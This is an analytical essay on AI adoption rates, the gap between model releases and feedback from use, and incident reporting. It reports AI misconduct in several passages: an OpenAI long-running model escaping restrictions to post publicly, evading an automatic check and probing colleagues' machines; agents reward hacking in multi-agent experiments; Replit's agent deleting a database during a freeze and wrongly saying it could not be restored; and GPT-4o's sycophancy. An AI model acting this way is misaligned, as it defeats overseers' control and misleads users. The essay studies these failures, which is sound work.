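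Many firms with access to AI use it lightly. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. In the survey, 69% of firms used AI. More than two thirds of the executives used it regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years.

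The US Census Bureau asks a narrower question, surveying a large sample of businesses every two weeks about whether they have used AI in the past fortnight. Until November 2025 it asked only about using AI to produce goods or services. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that the share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. When the Bureau began asking about any business function, the share jumped to about 18%, so the change of wording had about as large an effect as two years of growth.

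The broader series has risen steadily since then. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share of firms using AI at 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which uses the same survey, shows it rising from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% by the start of October 2026. That is about 1.6 percentage points every ten weeks, the average interval between OpenAI's flagship models. Health care rose from 18.1% to 27.6%, ahead of the average even though mistakes there can do serious harm. But the survey counts a clinic that uses a chatbot to write its newsletter the same as one that uses it for diagnosis.

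Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025, when about 18% of firms had adopted AI. The gap is partly explained by large firms, which employ more people and adopt more often. By October 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 staff used AI, against 23.8% of those with 20 to 49, according to Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Some workers also use AI without any formal decision by their employer, and those employers are unlikely to have anyone responsible for noticing and reporting the model's mistakes.

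*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, gives the best indication of how deeply firms use AI. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions, such as marketing or IT. The other 43%, about 8% of all American firms, used it in four or more. The number of functions measures breadth, though, since a firm can use a chatbot in four departments without connecting it to any of its systems. The share of firms with deep integration, in which a model has standing access and others depend on its output, may therefore be below 8%. Two thirds of the firms using AI used it only to help people with their tasks.

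Countries also differ in how they use the same models. In its January 2026 report on the capability overhang, OpenAI compared ChatGPT use in more than 70 countries. Among Plus subscribers, users in leading countries used three times as much reasoning as those in lagging countries. Leading countries used advanced tools, including data analysis and agents, two to four times as much per person as the typical country. Differences were much smaller for search, voice and image generation. Leading countries sent only 46% more messages per user for information seeking and creative media.

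Wealth does not explain this pattern, since Vietnam and Pakistan were among the heaviest users of agents. OpenAI cautions that a $20 subscription costs more relative to income in poorer countries, so subscribers there may be unusually keen. The differences between countries still matter for learning from deployment, because they are largest for the tools that can do the most damage when they fail. If an agent mishandles the invoice format of a country where few people use agents, the mistake could go unnoticed for several model generations, even if each model is sold there from the day of its release.

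### How many models arrive during one adoption cycle

The Census figures count users at a given moment, so they don't show how long a firm takes to get from a pilot to routine use, but they do show how far ahead firms plan. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that around 9% of firms in early 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and that adoption had reached the expected level by the end of June. TechInformed reports a similar comparison by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, in which over 20% of firms in the last quarter of 2025 expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. These totals can match even if the firms that adopted AI weren't the ones that planned to. Firms had been less accurate in 2023, when they expected the share to grow by more than a quarter in six months and it grew by 14%. Firms that made plans in December 2025,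 when GPT-5.2 was new, would have found GPT-5.5 on sale by June.

The notice that developers give before retiring a model is a rough minimum for how long deep integration takes. OpenAI gives customers at least six months before it retires a generally available model, so that they can evaluate the replacement, test their software and switch. Anthropic gives at least 60 days. These periods are for replacing a model in a system that already works. A first installation should usually take longer, because the firm must also connect the model to its systems and change how people work. *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar* (Estrada, 2026) reports that, after meeting other finance chiefs at Davos, Friar said deployment depends on return on investment, clean data and simpler systems. A stronger model does not by itself clean a firm's data, and Friar described the difficulty as "a change-management challenge, not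 a belief gap".

The number of new models released while a firm is adopting AI is the adoption time divided by the release interval. At one OpenAI flagship every ten weeks, that is two or three models for a firm that needs six months, five for a firm that needs a year, and about eight for a firm that needs 18 months.

Suppose a firm had chosen GPT-5 on the day of its release, 7 August 2025, and taken a year to connect it to its payment system. By the time it went live, OpenAI would have released GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.5 and 5.6. The firm would have had four months of routine use before OpenAI shut GPT-5 down on 11 December 2026. The double payments in the earlier example with twenty firms took six months to show up, so they would probably not have appeared before the shutdown. A firm that had spent the same year connecting Claude Opus 4.1 would have gone live on the day Anthropic retired it.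 The time available for learning about a model in routine use is its service life minus the adoption time, which can be zero for slow adopters.

The length of task that AI can complete is a rough measure of how far apart these models are. According to OpenAI's January report, that length doubles roughly every seven months. At that rate, it grows by about a quarter in ten weeks, and to about three times its original value over the five releases during a year-long adoption.

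### When the model changes without a new decision to adopt

The calculation above assumes that firms adopt each model separately, but for many products they don't. Once a firm has approved ChatGPT and trained its staff, OpenAI can replace the model behind it overnight, and the same is true of many coding tools. The slow work of approval and training then happens once, and each later model reaches the firm as soon as it comes out.

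Chat users move quickly to new models. In January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5's release, GPT-4o accounted for only 0.1% of ChatGPT's daily traffic, according to *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Models in February 2026* (2026). OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February but will keep it available to other companies' software for another eleven months, until 14 January 2027.

Software companies can also choose to be switched to new models automatically. OpenAI offers an API name, "chat-latest", that always leads to a current ChatGPT model. The company introduced it on 5 May 2026 and had changed the model behind it four times by early October. OpenAI recommends its named models for production use, which suggests it expects customers' working systems to need more stability than a chat window does.

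Fast switching can also shorten the feedback lag considerably. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026 and three days later fixed a bug that had made both worse at understanding images. It fixed a smaller image bug in GPT-5.4 eight days after that model's release. OpenAI does not say whether customers or its own staff found these bugs, but both were found and fixed well within one release interval. An image fault can appear as soon as somebody sends a picture, so finding it does not require a new adoption cycle.

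Some lessons also carry over from one model to the next. A firm's weekly payment check will catch double payments by any model. The developer can turn the corrected invoices that caused trouble into a test and run it on every successor, checking for failures that customers found in the old model even if no customer has used the new one for long. For a firm that already uses AI to pay invoices, this largely resolves the worry that five models arrive during one adoption cycle.

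When users are switched to a new model automatically, it is used immediately for the tasks they already do with AI, but its new abilities are used only once people change how they work. Automatic switching therefore does much less for a firm that uses AI only to tidy up its emails, since the firm may go on doing just that with a stronger model. OpenAI's country figures fit this, since the largest differences between countries are in tools that require people to delegate work.

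Switching models can also mean that lessons learned from the old one no longer apply. A bookkeeper who knows that the old model confuses two suppliers will look for that mistake, and may miss a different one made by the new model. OpenAI advises customers to run typical requests on both models and compare the results before they switch.

Google now redirects requests even when software names a particular model. Since 1 December 2026, it has sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, although it had warned customers that the change could break existing software. On 15 December, nine weeks after Argon's release, it will start sending requests for Argon to Carbon. It advised Argon's customers to review their time and output limits, because Carbon may reason for longer on complex tasks.

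OpenAI and Anthropic instead let requests to a retired model fail. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned users of the company's automation software that workflows calling Claude Opus 4 or Sonnet 4 would stop working unless they chose a replacement. When a request fails, the payments stop, but the firm learns that it needs to test another model. Redirecting the request keeps the payments moving and gives the developer immediate evidence about the new model, but a firm that missed the notice may not realise that its own tests no longer apply. If suppliers then complain, the firm will have more trouble tracing the problem to the model.

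### More code but few more releases

Programming is the best place to see the effects of automatic switching, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools switch models quickly. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and work on it together. They used Microsoft's internal records to identify when developers began using AI tools. They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier, because many people who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately.

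Researchers distinguished tools that complete a line of code as the programmer types, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone on a task. Adopting the first kind increased the number of commits (saved bundles of changes) by about 40%. The cumulative increase was about 140% with the second kind and 180% with the third. The gains also followed the timing of major model launches, which supports the view that people who have adopted a product benefit quickly from new models.

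But the gains shrank at each later stage of production. Developers who used all three kinds of tool wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code and made 2.8 times as many commits, but worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases. Demirer and colleagues also examined four marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any.

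Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and deciding when to publish. In their model, each stage combines the code that reaches it with human effort, and neither can easily replace the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that extra code is useless without extra human effort. If code X and human effort H count equally, which is an assumption made here for illustration, the output of one stage is

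Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

Both inputs start at 1. If people work as before, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%, and increasing it without limit raises output by only 26%. Beyond a doubling, a better coding model adds very little until it also takes over some of the reviewing.

Learning from deployment faces the same bottleneck. Developers can learn from the faults that reviewers catch before release, but many others appear only when people run the finished program. Dividing the two averages suggests that developers wrote about thirteen times as much code per release as before. Each release may therefore contain far more AI-written code that could fail, but the marketplace figures don't show that more people are using the programs and finding the faults.

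The study leaves out software that companies build for their own use, which would usually include a tool for paying invoices. It measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads, which do not show whether people ignore the new apps because the apps are poor or because people have not discovered them yet. Adopters may also have started using AI just as they took on more work, although similar tests with non-AI coding tools support the main result. Demirer and colleagues warn that the figures may not apply to other fields, since software is by far the most advanced use of generative AI. But if the bottleneck is human review, firms in other fields will also face it when they connect a model to work that somebody has to approve.

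## Who uses new models first, and what their failures show

The programmers Demirer and colleagues studied took up AI before most other workers and are not typical of later users. Early users tend to be more skilled with the tools and to choose different tasks. They may also check output differently and report failures that others would put up with. A developer that studies a model's first months is mostly studying early users, and this selection effect can make the model look safer or more dangerous than it will prove in wider use.

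### How early users differ

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude. For the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations from one week in February and compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users' conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. The difference was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow task, and about 4 when it also allowed for country, model and type of use. Anthropic used Claude to judge success, so the measure could miss mistakes that Claude did not recognise.

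Long-standing users were most common in conversations about AI research, revising manuscripts and raising money for start-ups, while newer users were most common in conversations about haikus, sports scores and party food. Personal matters made up 38% of conversations for people who had signed up a year earlier and 44% for the newest users.

Anthropic offers two explanations for the higher success rate. People may get better at using Claude with practice, or people who were already skilled may have signed up first. If practice explains it, newcomers will catch up within months, and the early record will be misleading only briefly. If skilled people came first, the difference may last. Anthropic also points out that it cannot observe people who signed up a year ago and have since left. Some of them probably left because Claude failed them, so the sample may be missing the most dissatisfied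 users.

The June edition links usage records to a survey of about 9,700 Claude users. Anthropic (2026) found that about 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematical jobs, which make up 4% of American employment. Only 12% of respondents were women. The survey excluded people with fewer than five sessions and does not represent the general population, but computing's share of respondents was close to its share of Claude use. Anthropic describes its early adopters as "highly technical" and says the most recent users, who would include most accounts clerks, bring tasks from lower-paid work.

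It is less clear that early users check output more closely. In the March data, long-standing users went back and forth with Claude more and were less likely to hand over a whole task in one instruction, which gave them more chances to notice mistakes. But technical users favour Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, where people delegate more. In June, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in Anthropic's chat and office tools, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post had one human prompt.

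Heavy users may also have too much output to check. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimate that even the company's non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. Staff have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. So an expert working through one document with a chatbot probably checks its output carefully, but may not do so when running a dozen agents.

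Early users probably also report failures more readily. Programmers are used to filing bug reports and can often describe a fault precisely enough for someone to reproduce it. A clerk who gets a strange result may assume she asked the wrong question. Anthropic's figures cover success and delegation but not complaints, so this difference is plausible but unmeasured.

### The same model with different users

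An invented example shows how much the mix of users can matter. Suppose a model's failures harm 1% of the tasks that careful users give it and 5% of the tasks that other people give it, because careful users catch more mistakes in time. In the first months, careful users account for 95% of tasks, and the overall rate of harm is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 5% = 1.2%.

Later, when the model has spread and careful users account for only 30% of tasks, the rate is

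0.30 × 1% + 0.70 × 5% = 3.8%.

The rate has more than tripled, though the model has not changed. With a new flagship every ten weeks or so, a developer may have to decide on the successor while the observed rate is still 1.2%. The successor will look safe too if the same careful people are the first to try it.

The mix of users can also make a better model look worse. Suppose the successor halves both rates, to 0.5% and 2.5%. If everybody switches to it at once, careful users again account for 30% of tasks, and its overall rate is 1.9%. A developer that compared this with the first model's early rate of 1.2% would conclude that the successor was more dangerous, although it is safer for every user.

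The developer can correct for the difference between early and later users by measuring harm rates separately for careful and less careful users. If it has records of 10,000 early tasks, about 500 will come from less careful users, and about 25 of those will have caused harm. That is enough to estimate their harm rate at 5%, give or take two percentage points, and to predict roughly what will happen when such users become the majority. But this only works if the developer can tell which users are careful, and if the few careless early users resemble the many who come later. Someone who eagerly tries a new tool and never checks its output may behave quite differently from a clerk whose employer has switched it on for the whole office. In a staged release, the developer can reduce this problem by including some ordinary users in the first group.

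Differences in how often users report harm can hide the change completely. Suppose, again for illustration, that careful users report half of the harms they suffer and other users report a tenth. Careful users then report harm on 0.5% of their tasks (half of 1%), and so do the others (a tenth of 5%). The developer therefore receives reports on 0.5% of tasks whatever the mix of users, even if the true rate of harm rises from 1.2% to 3.8%.

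### Users who push models hardest

Early users can also make a model look worse than it will be for most people, because they ask more of it. OpenAI found that power users used seven times as much reasoning as typical ChatGPT Plus subscribers. They also used almost three times as much per message, which suggests that they asked harder questions as well as using the product more often. In *AI for self empowerment*, OpenAI adds that they apply the most advanced capabilities across a wider range of tasks. The comparison leaves out subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan and companies using the API, so it probably misses the most demanding users. OpenAI sorted people by how heavily they used ChatGPT, not by when they started, but the heaviest and earliest users probably overlap.

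Suppose a flaw affects 2% of tasks in which an agent has access to a company's accounts, and no other tasks. If such tasks make up a fifth of what the first users do, the flaw appears in 0.4% of all tasks. If millions of people then start using the agent only for help with email, the share of accounts tasks might fall to 1%, and the flaw would appear in 0.02% of all tasks. A developer watching the overall rate would see it fall twentyfold and might credit its latest update, even though the flaw would still affect 2% of tasks in which the agent has access to a company's accounts.

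Demanding early users are still very useful for learning. They may find the double payments months before an ordinary firm would, while few firms are at risk. Their discoveries matter more when a developer makes an advanced ability easy to use, as OpenAI did when GPT-5 began choosing automatically whether to reason at length. A failure that had affected only a few enthusiasts could then reach almost all users within days.

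Early users reveal less about failures that occur when the user is inexperienced, worried or too trusting. In the June edition, Anthropic found that the share of personal conversations rose from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, as people turned from business letters and slide decks to emotional support, medical questions and investment advice. A programmer who tests an agent for hours on a large codebase is unlikely to find out how a frightened patient will interpret an ambiguous sentence about a dose.

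People who know less about a job may trust AI with more of it. In a survey, respondents in their first year of work estimated that AI could do a larger share of their tasks than respondents with at least 15 years' experience did, by about 10 percentage points. This may be partly because beginners do simpler tasks. But if beginners also overlook mistakes that an experienced colleague would catch, the failures will be concentrated among the people least able to recognise them.

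The early record likely overstates how often agents fail at ambitious work, relative to all use, and understates how often people are harmed by relying on ordinary answers, so a single correction factor cannot fix it.

### Attackers as early adopters

Criminals can try a new tool without a compliance office's approval. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used software that lets AI agents search a target for weaknesses and exploit them. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that this software was designed for testing an organisation's defences, and that the NCSC found such tools work faster than unaided people, search exhaustively and cost little to run.

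CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina that required little of the attacker, who named the target and asked an AI agent to find a way in without telling it how. The agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. CrowdStrike, the security company that studied the attack, is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents.

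These attackers adopted agents early, but they did not need the newest models. Eric Loui of CrowdStrike said the groups often use older models whose safeguards are easy to overcome, including open-weight ones such as China's DeepSeek. A model's worst misuse may therefore come long after its release, once somebody has written software that makes full use of it. If the model is open-weight, its developer can't see what people do with their own copies. Other attackers buy access to closed models from illegal resellers, so the developer may still have a record of the attack, but under another customer's name.

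Defenders are slower for reasons that better models will not quickly remove. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, set out these reasons in September in *One does not simply defend agentically*, which Martin (2026) summarises in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker's agent gets a clear signal when a break-in works, and automated tools handle clear signals well. A defender often cannot tell whether a measure has worked, and a mistaken one can shut down the system it was meant to protect, so somebody has to weigh each step and answer for it. By November, CyberScoop was reporting that American policymakers were worried about outages that appeared to be partly caused by the rush to fix flaws AI had found.

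The NCSC's findings therefore support the exception Kapoor and Narayanan made for misuse, but they also support the case for resilience. Attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the agency thought ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

Even specialists took up to twelve weeks to recognise and publicly announce the rise in AI-assisted attacks, about as long as OpenAI took to replace GPT-6 Astra. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes Britain and the United States, warned that AI would transform cyber attack and defence within months. On 22 September, Martin reported that no comparable rise in attacks had yet appeared. On 3 November, in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, he reported that software makers were repairing far more flaws, but that experts had not observed a matching rise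 in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September.

These dates only roughly measure the lag. The NCSC may have known about the attacks before it wrote about them, and the earlier statements may refer to a different kind of count. Victims who have read about AI agents are also more likely to suspect one, which could explain some of the apparent rise.

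Attackers do not report their successes, so this evidence comes from victims, who can report only the attacks they notice. According to Martin, current tools are easy to detect because they generate so much suspicious activity, but the NCSC warns that future ones may be stealthier. If they are, reported attacks could fall while successful ones rise.

### What incident databases miss

Outsiders who want to study AI failures mostly rely on public databases that draw heavily on press reports, such as the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares the way incidents reach such databases to a funnel. Among other steps, somebody must recognise that AI caused the harm, and the story must then reach a person who will report it. The biases at each stage multiply. Suppose people notice half of all harms, trace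 a fifth of those to AI, and get a tenth of those into the press. The database would then contain 1% of the harms. If harms to one group were half as likely to get through each of the three stages, the database would contain one eighth of 1% of them.

The paper contrasts an American chatbot whose shocking answer spreads on social media with a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. The chatbot incident will almost certainly enter a database, but the lender may eventually replace its model without anybody having identified the pattern. The double payments would probably go unrecorded too, since the supplier can return the money and journalists have no reason to investigate.

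Incident counts based on press reports are also more likely to include novel failures. The first company to lose money to an AI invoice system might make the news, but the thousandth would not. These counts may therefore fall as a failure becomes more common, which would make them a poor guide to the effects of adoption.

*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that only a very small fraction of the incidents in the press reach the AI Incident Database, almost all of them through English-language reports. A single prolific contributor often submits many of the reports on an incident. One such contributor described stopping the search for more articles when new ones added nothing interesting or when time ran out. The data therefore reflect people's reporting habits more than how often AI systems fail.

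Incident databases are heavily skewed toward certain countries and companies. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that 46.9% of the incidents in another database, AIAAIC, came from the United States, 6.5% from Britain and 5.9% from China. In the AI Incident Database, the carmaker Tesla had deployed the system in 39 cases and OpenAI in 20. Car crashes are probably more likely to be reported because they happen in public, while a bad answer usually appears on one person's screen. A company's fame probably affects reporting too. In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, OpenAI had more incidents than any company registered with the American securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. The study warns that databases overrepresent large AI companies in English-speaking countries.

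Slow harms are especially hard to capture. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and found that this method favours sudden, alarming events and those that lead to legal action. A child may gradually become dependent on a chatbot without any single event that someone could report. All the accounts in the collection came from journalists, litigants, regulators or companies, and none came from a child.

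Combining these databases with a developer's own records would not remove the bias, because early users and press reports both come disproportionately from some of the same places. After adjusting for population, Anthropic found that 20 countries accounted for 48% of Claude use in February 2026, up from 45% three months earlier. If both sources show few failures in a country where hardly anyone uses AI agents and few English-language journalists work, their agreement is weak evidence that the agents work well there.

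Developers hold incident reports that never reach the press, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders cannot analyse incidents or hold developers to account while those reports stay internal. It cites a draft of the European Union's code of practice for AI that would require signatories to tell authorities what led to a serious incident and to analyse its root cause. That would help with rare disasters, but a duplicate payment to a supplier would hardly count as a serious incident, so reporting the first signs of a common flaw would still be voluntary.

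## Failures that appear only in long-running or deeply integrated use

Better reporting would still miss some failures, because they can occur only after people have used a model for a long time or given it a great deal of access. A model's record of tidying a million emails, for example, is no evidence of how it would handle a year of bookkeeping. Developers now release a model's successor long before any customer has used the model for a year.

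### How length and depth produce new failures

Small error rates add up over a long task. Suppose a long-horizon agent, an AI system that works on a task by itself for hours, days or longer, makes a damaging mistake on one step in a thousand. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one in a ten-step task is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%. In a 1,000-step task, it is about 63%. Testers who ran only ten-step tasks would conclude that the agent almost always succeeds. A real agent catches some of its own mistakes, which lowers the figure, but it also builds on the ones it misses.

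Giving a model access to other systems makes each of its mistakes more serious. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call this "action amplification". If a chatbot misreads a total, a clerk sees a wrong number. If the same model has standing access to the accounts, it enters the wrong number in the ledger, and the tax return already depends on it by the time anyone checks.

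Checking actions one at a time can also let through a sequence that nobody would approve as a whole. An agent might change a supplier's bank details, raise a payment limit and pay an invoice. Each step is routine for an accounts department, but together they can send a large sum to a thief. Kasneci and Kasneci describe the same weakness in conversations, where a user can spread a harmful request over several harmless-looking messages to get past tests that are applied to each message separately.

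Agents can also forget instructions during long runs. If a firm tells an agent on Monday never to pay more than £10,000 without approval, that instruction may be thousands of steps back by Thursday. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training them to remember kept them better behaved for longer. However, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that agents sometimes break a rule against cheating even while referring to it in their reasoning.

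Other failures appear only when several agents work together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied reward hacking (cheating on a task to pass an automated check) in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When Vaid told them that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, although agents of this kind rarely cheated when working alone. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. The cheating also carried over to new problems. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

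These experiments gave agents an easy opportunity to cheat, so the percentages do not show how often agents cheat in ordinary offices. But the experiments do show that a test of one agent can miss what a team of the same agents will do. A firm that runs a single agent cannot discover this failure however long it waits, and few firms yet run many agents on shared work. Agents can also influence one another outside experiments. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had been communicating and collaborating.

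People's behaviour also changes with long use. A bookkeeper who has checked five hundred correct payments will probably check the next five hundred less carefully. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for the growing difference between how much people rely on a system and how much its record justifies. They argue that severe failures may be too rare to correct this difference, so it first becomes visible in a case with serious consequences. This is a hypothesis, and they offer no measurement of it. There is some evidence, however, that people make more mistakes when an AI they are using is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, cites small or non-randomised studies in which the accuracy of people reading scans fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

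### What OpenAI found in a long-running model

OpenAI learned about several of these problems from its own staff. It had built a general-purpose model to work by itself for very long periods, and in May 2026 it announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. OpenAI gave staff limited access to the model and monitored what the model did. In July, OpenAI described what went wrong.

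Earlier models had usually stopped and gone back to the user when they reached the limits of what the company's systems allowed. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes it got past them. In one case it was working on a public contest to train a small language model quickly. OpenAI had told it to post its results only in the company's internal chat, but under the contest's rules entrants were supposed to post publicly. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the restrictions that should have kept it offline, then posted publicly. In another case, an automatic check blocked something the model was trying to do, and the model rearranged the work so that the check no longer recognised it. It said so openly in its reasoning and in its comments to the user.

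OpenAI's tests before deployment caught none of this behaviour. The company says that tests designed for models that work for shorter periods may miss what a more persistent model does. OpenAI also compared the model with earlier ones, which had given up on the public posting. Their record therefore made the restrictions look stronger than they were, and any amount of further experience with those models would have given the same impression.

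OpenAI paused access and rebuilt its safeguards. It turned the incidents into new tests and found that models that did better on them also behaved more safely in real use. It trained the model to follow its instructions for longer and to take fewer unwanted actions without permission. It added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of the model's actions and can pause the session and alert the user. If the alarm is false, the user can let the work continue. OpenAI also gave staff better tools for inspecting long sessions.

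OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model had no good reason to explore other machines assigned to the employee it was working for, but did so anyway, and it tried but failed to get into colleagues' machines. OpenAI then restored limited access, and by 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

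OpenAI concludes that the episode "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The episode is good evidence that use can reveal failures that tests miss, and that a developer can complete the whole learning loop before the public is exposed. But the learning came from a small group doing long, demanding work under close observation, and did not depend on wide adoption. A hundred times as many people asking short questions would have found none of these failures. The episode therefore supports the small, closely observed trials that Gans recommends more than it supports a campaign to get everyone using AI.

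The evidence that the repair worked is weaker. The replays came from the same incidents that had guided the new safeguards, and OpenAI notes that a replayed run may not repeat the original behaviour. Several quiet weeks are also weak evidence about rare failures. If a serious failure occurred in one of every thousand long sessions, it would take about 3,000 sessions to be fairly sure of seeing one, and OpenAI has not published how many there were. OpenAI deliberately made the monitor cautious at first and is still adjusting it to interrupt people less often.

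OpenAI quickly withdrew the public posting, but other entrants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it. One of these came from an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Withdrawing the model would not have recalled the information, which was fortunately harmless.

### Four failures with dates

OpenAI did not date the first incident or the pause, so its account does not show how the feedback lag compares with the release interval. The table makes that comparison for four cases from outside the laboratory. The first known harm is the earliest one with a public date, though earlier harms may have occurred. The last column counts the models released between the first known harm and the fix, or public recognition if there has been no fix.

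| Case | Release or start of use | First known harm | Public recognition | Fix | Newer models by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update flatters users | 24–25 Apr 2025 | By 27 Apr 2025 | By 29 Apr 2025 | 27–29 Apr 2025 | None |
| Replit's agent deletes a database | About 9 Jul 2025 (start of the user's project) | 18 Jul 2025 | 18 Jul 2025 | Began 19–20 Jul 2025 | None |
| ChatGPT's safeguards weaken in long conversations | Early 2023 (first such safeguards) | Apr 2025 | Aug 2025 | Oct 2025, extended May 2026 | GPT-5 by Oct 2025; GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5 by May 2026 |
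| Endoscopists find fewer growths without AI | Late 2021 | By Mar 2022 (disputed) | By Sep 2025 | None agreed | Every ChatGPT model up to GPT-5, though these are a different kind of AI |

The GPT-4o case was the fastest from release to repair. OpenAI finished rolling out an update on Friday 25 April 2025, and by Sunday it was clear that ChatGPT had become sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports from users by then.

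OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users first, and they liked it. Its automatic tests also gave good results, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI launched it anyway. The staged release missed the fault because people often enjoy flattery, so their approval could not reveal it. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that together these changes weakened the part of training that had limited flattery. Afterwards it added a sycophancy test to its release process and committed to blocking launches over such problems.

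Even so, two days of use could not show how months of agreement affect somebody's judgement. The excessive praise was easier to detect, because users could recognise it within a few messages and hundreds of thousands of them could compare notes over a weekend. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In May it also said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, so the kind of use that made sycophancy dangerous had grown since GPT-4o's original release.

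One failure of Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs software for customers, depended more on deep integration than on long use. Fortune (2025) reports that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the agent when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. He had declared a freeze, telling the agent to change nothing. The agent also wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page dates the deletion to 18 July 2025, and according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, Lemkin had worked with the agent for nine days by then.

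Someone who asked the agent for a single piece of code could not have encountered this failure. It required a project with a real database, an instruction the agent had to follow, and permission to change the data. The damage was visible and came from a single event, and the victim had a large audience and could readily suspect the agent. The Stack reports that Replit began rolling out fixes the same weekend, including one that separates the development database from the one customers depend on. That separation works whichever model Replit uses for its agent, as a firm's weekly payment check would.

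The weakness of ChatGPT's safeguards in long conversations took much longer to recognize. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April after extensive interactions with ChatGPT were suing OpenAI (Edwards, 2025). OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. Since early 2023, OpenAI had trained its models to direct people in distress towards help. A model might do so at first but, many messages later, give an answer that the training should have prevented.

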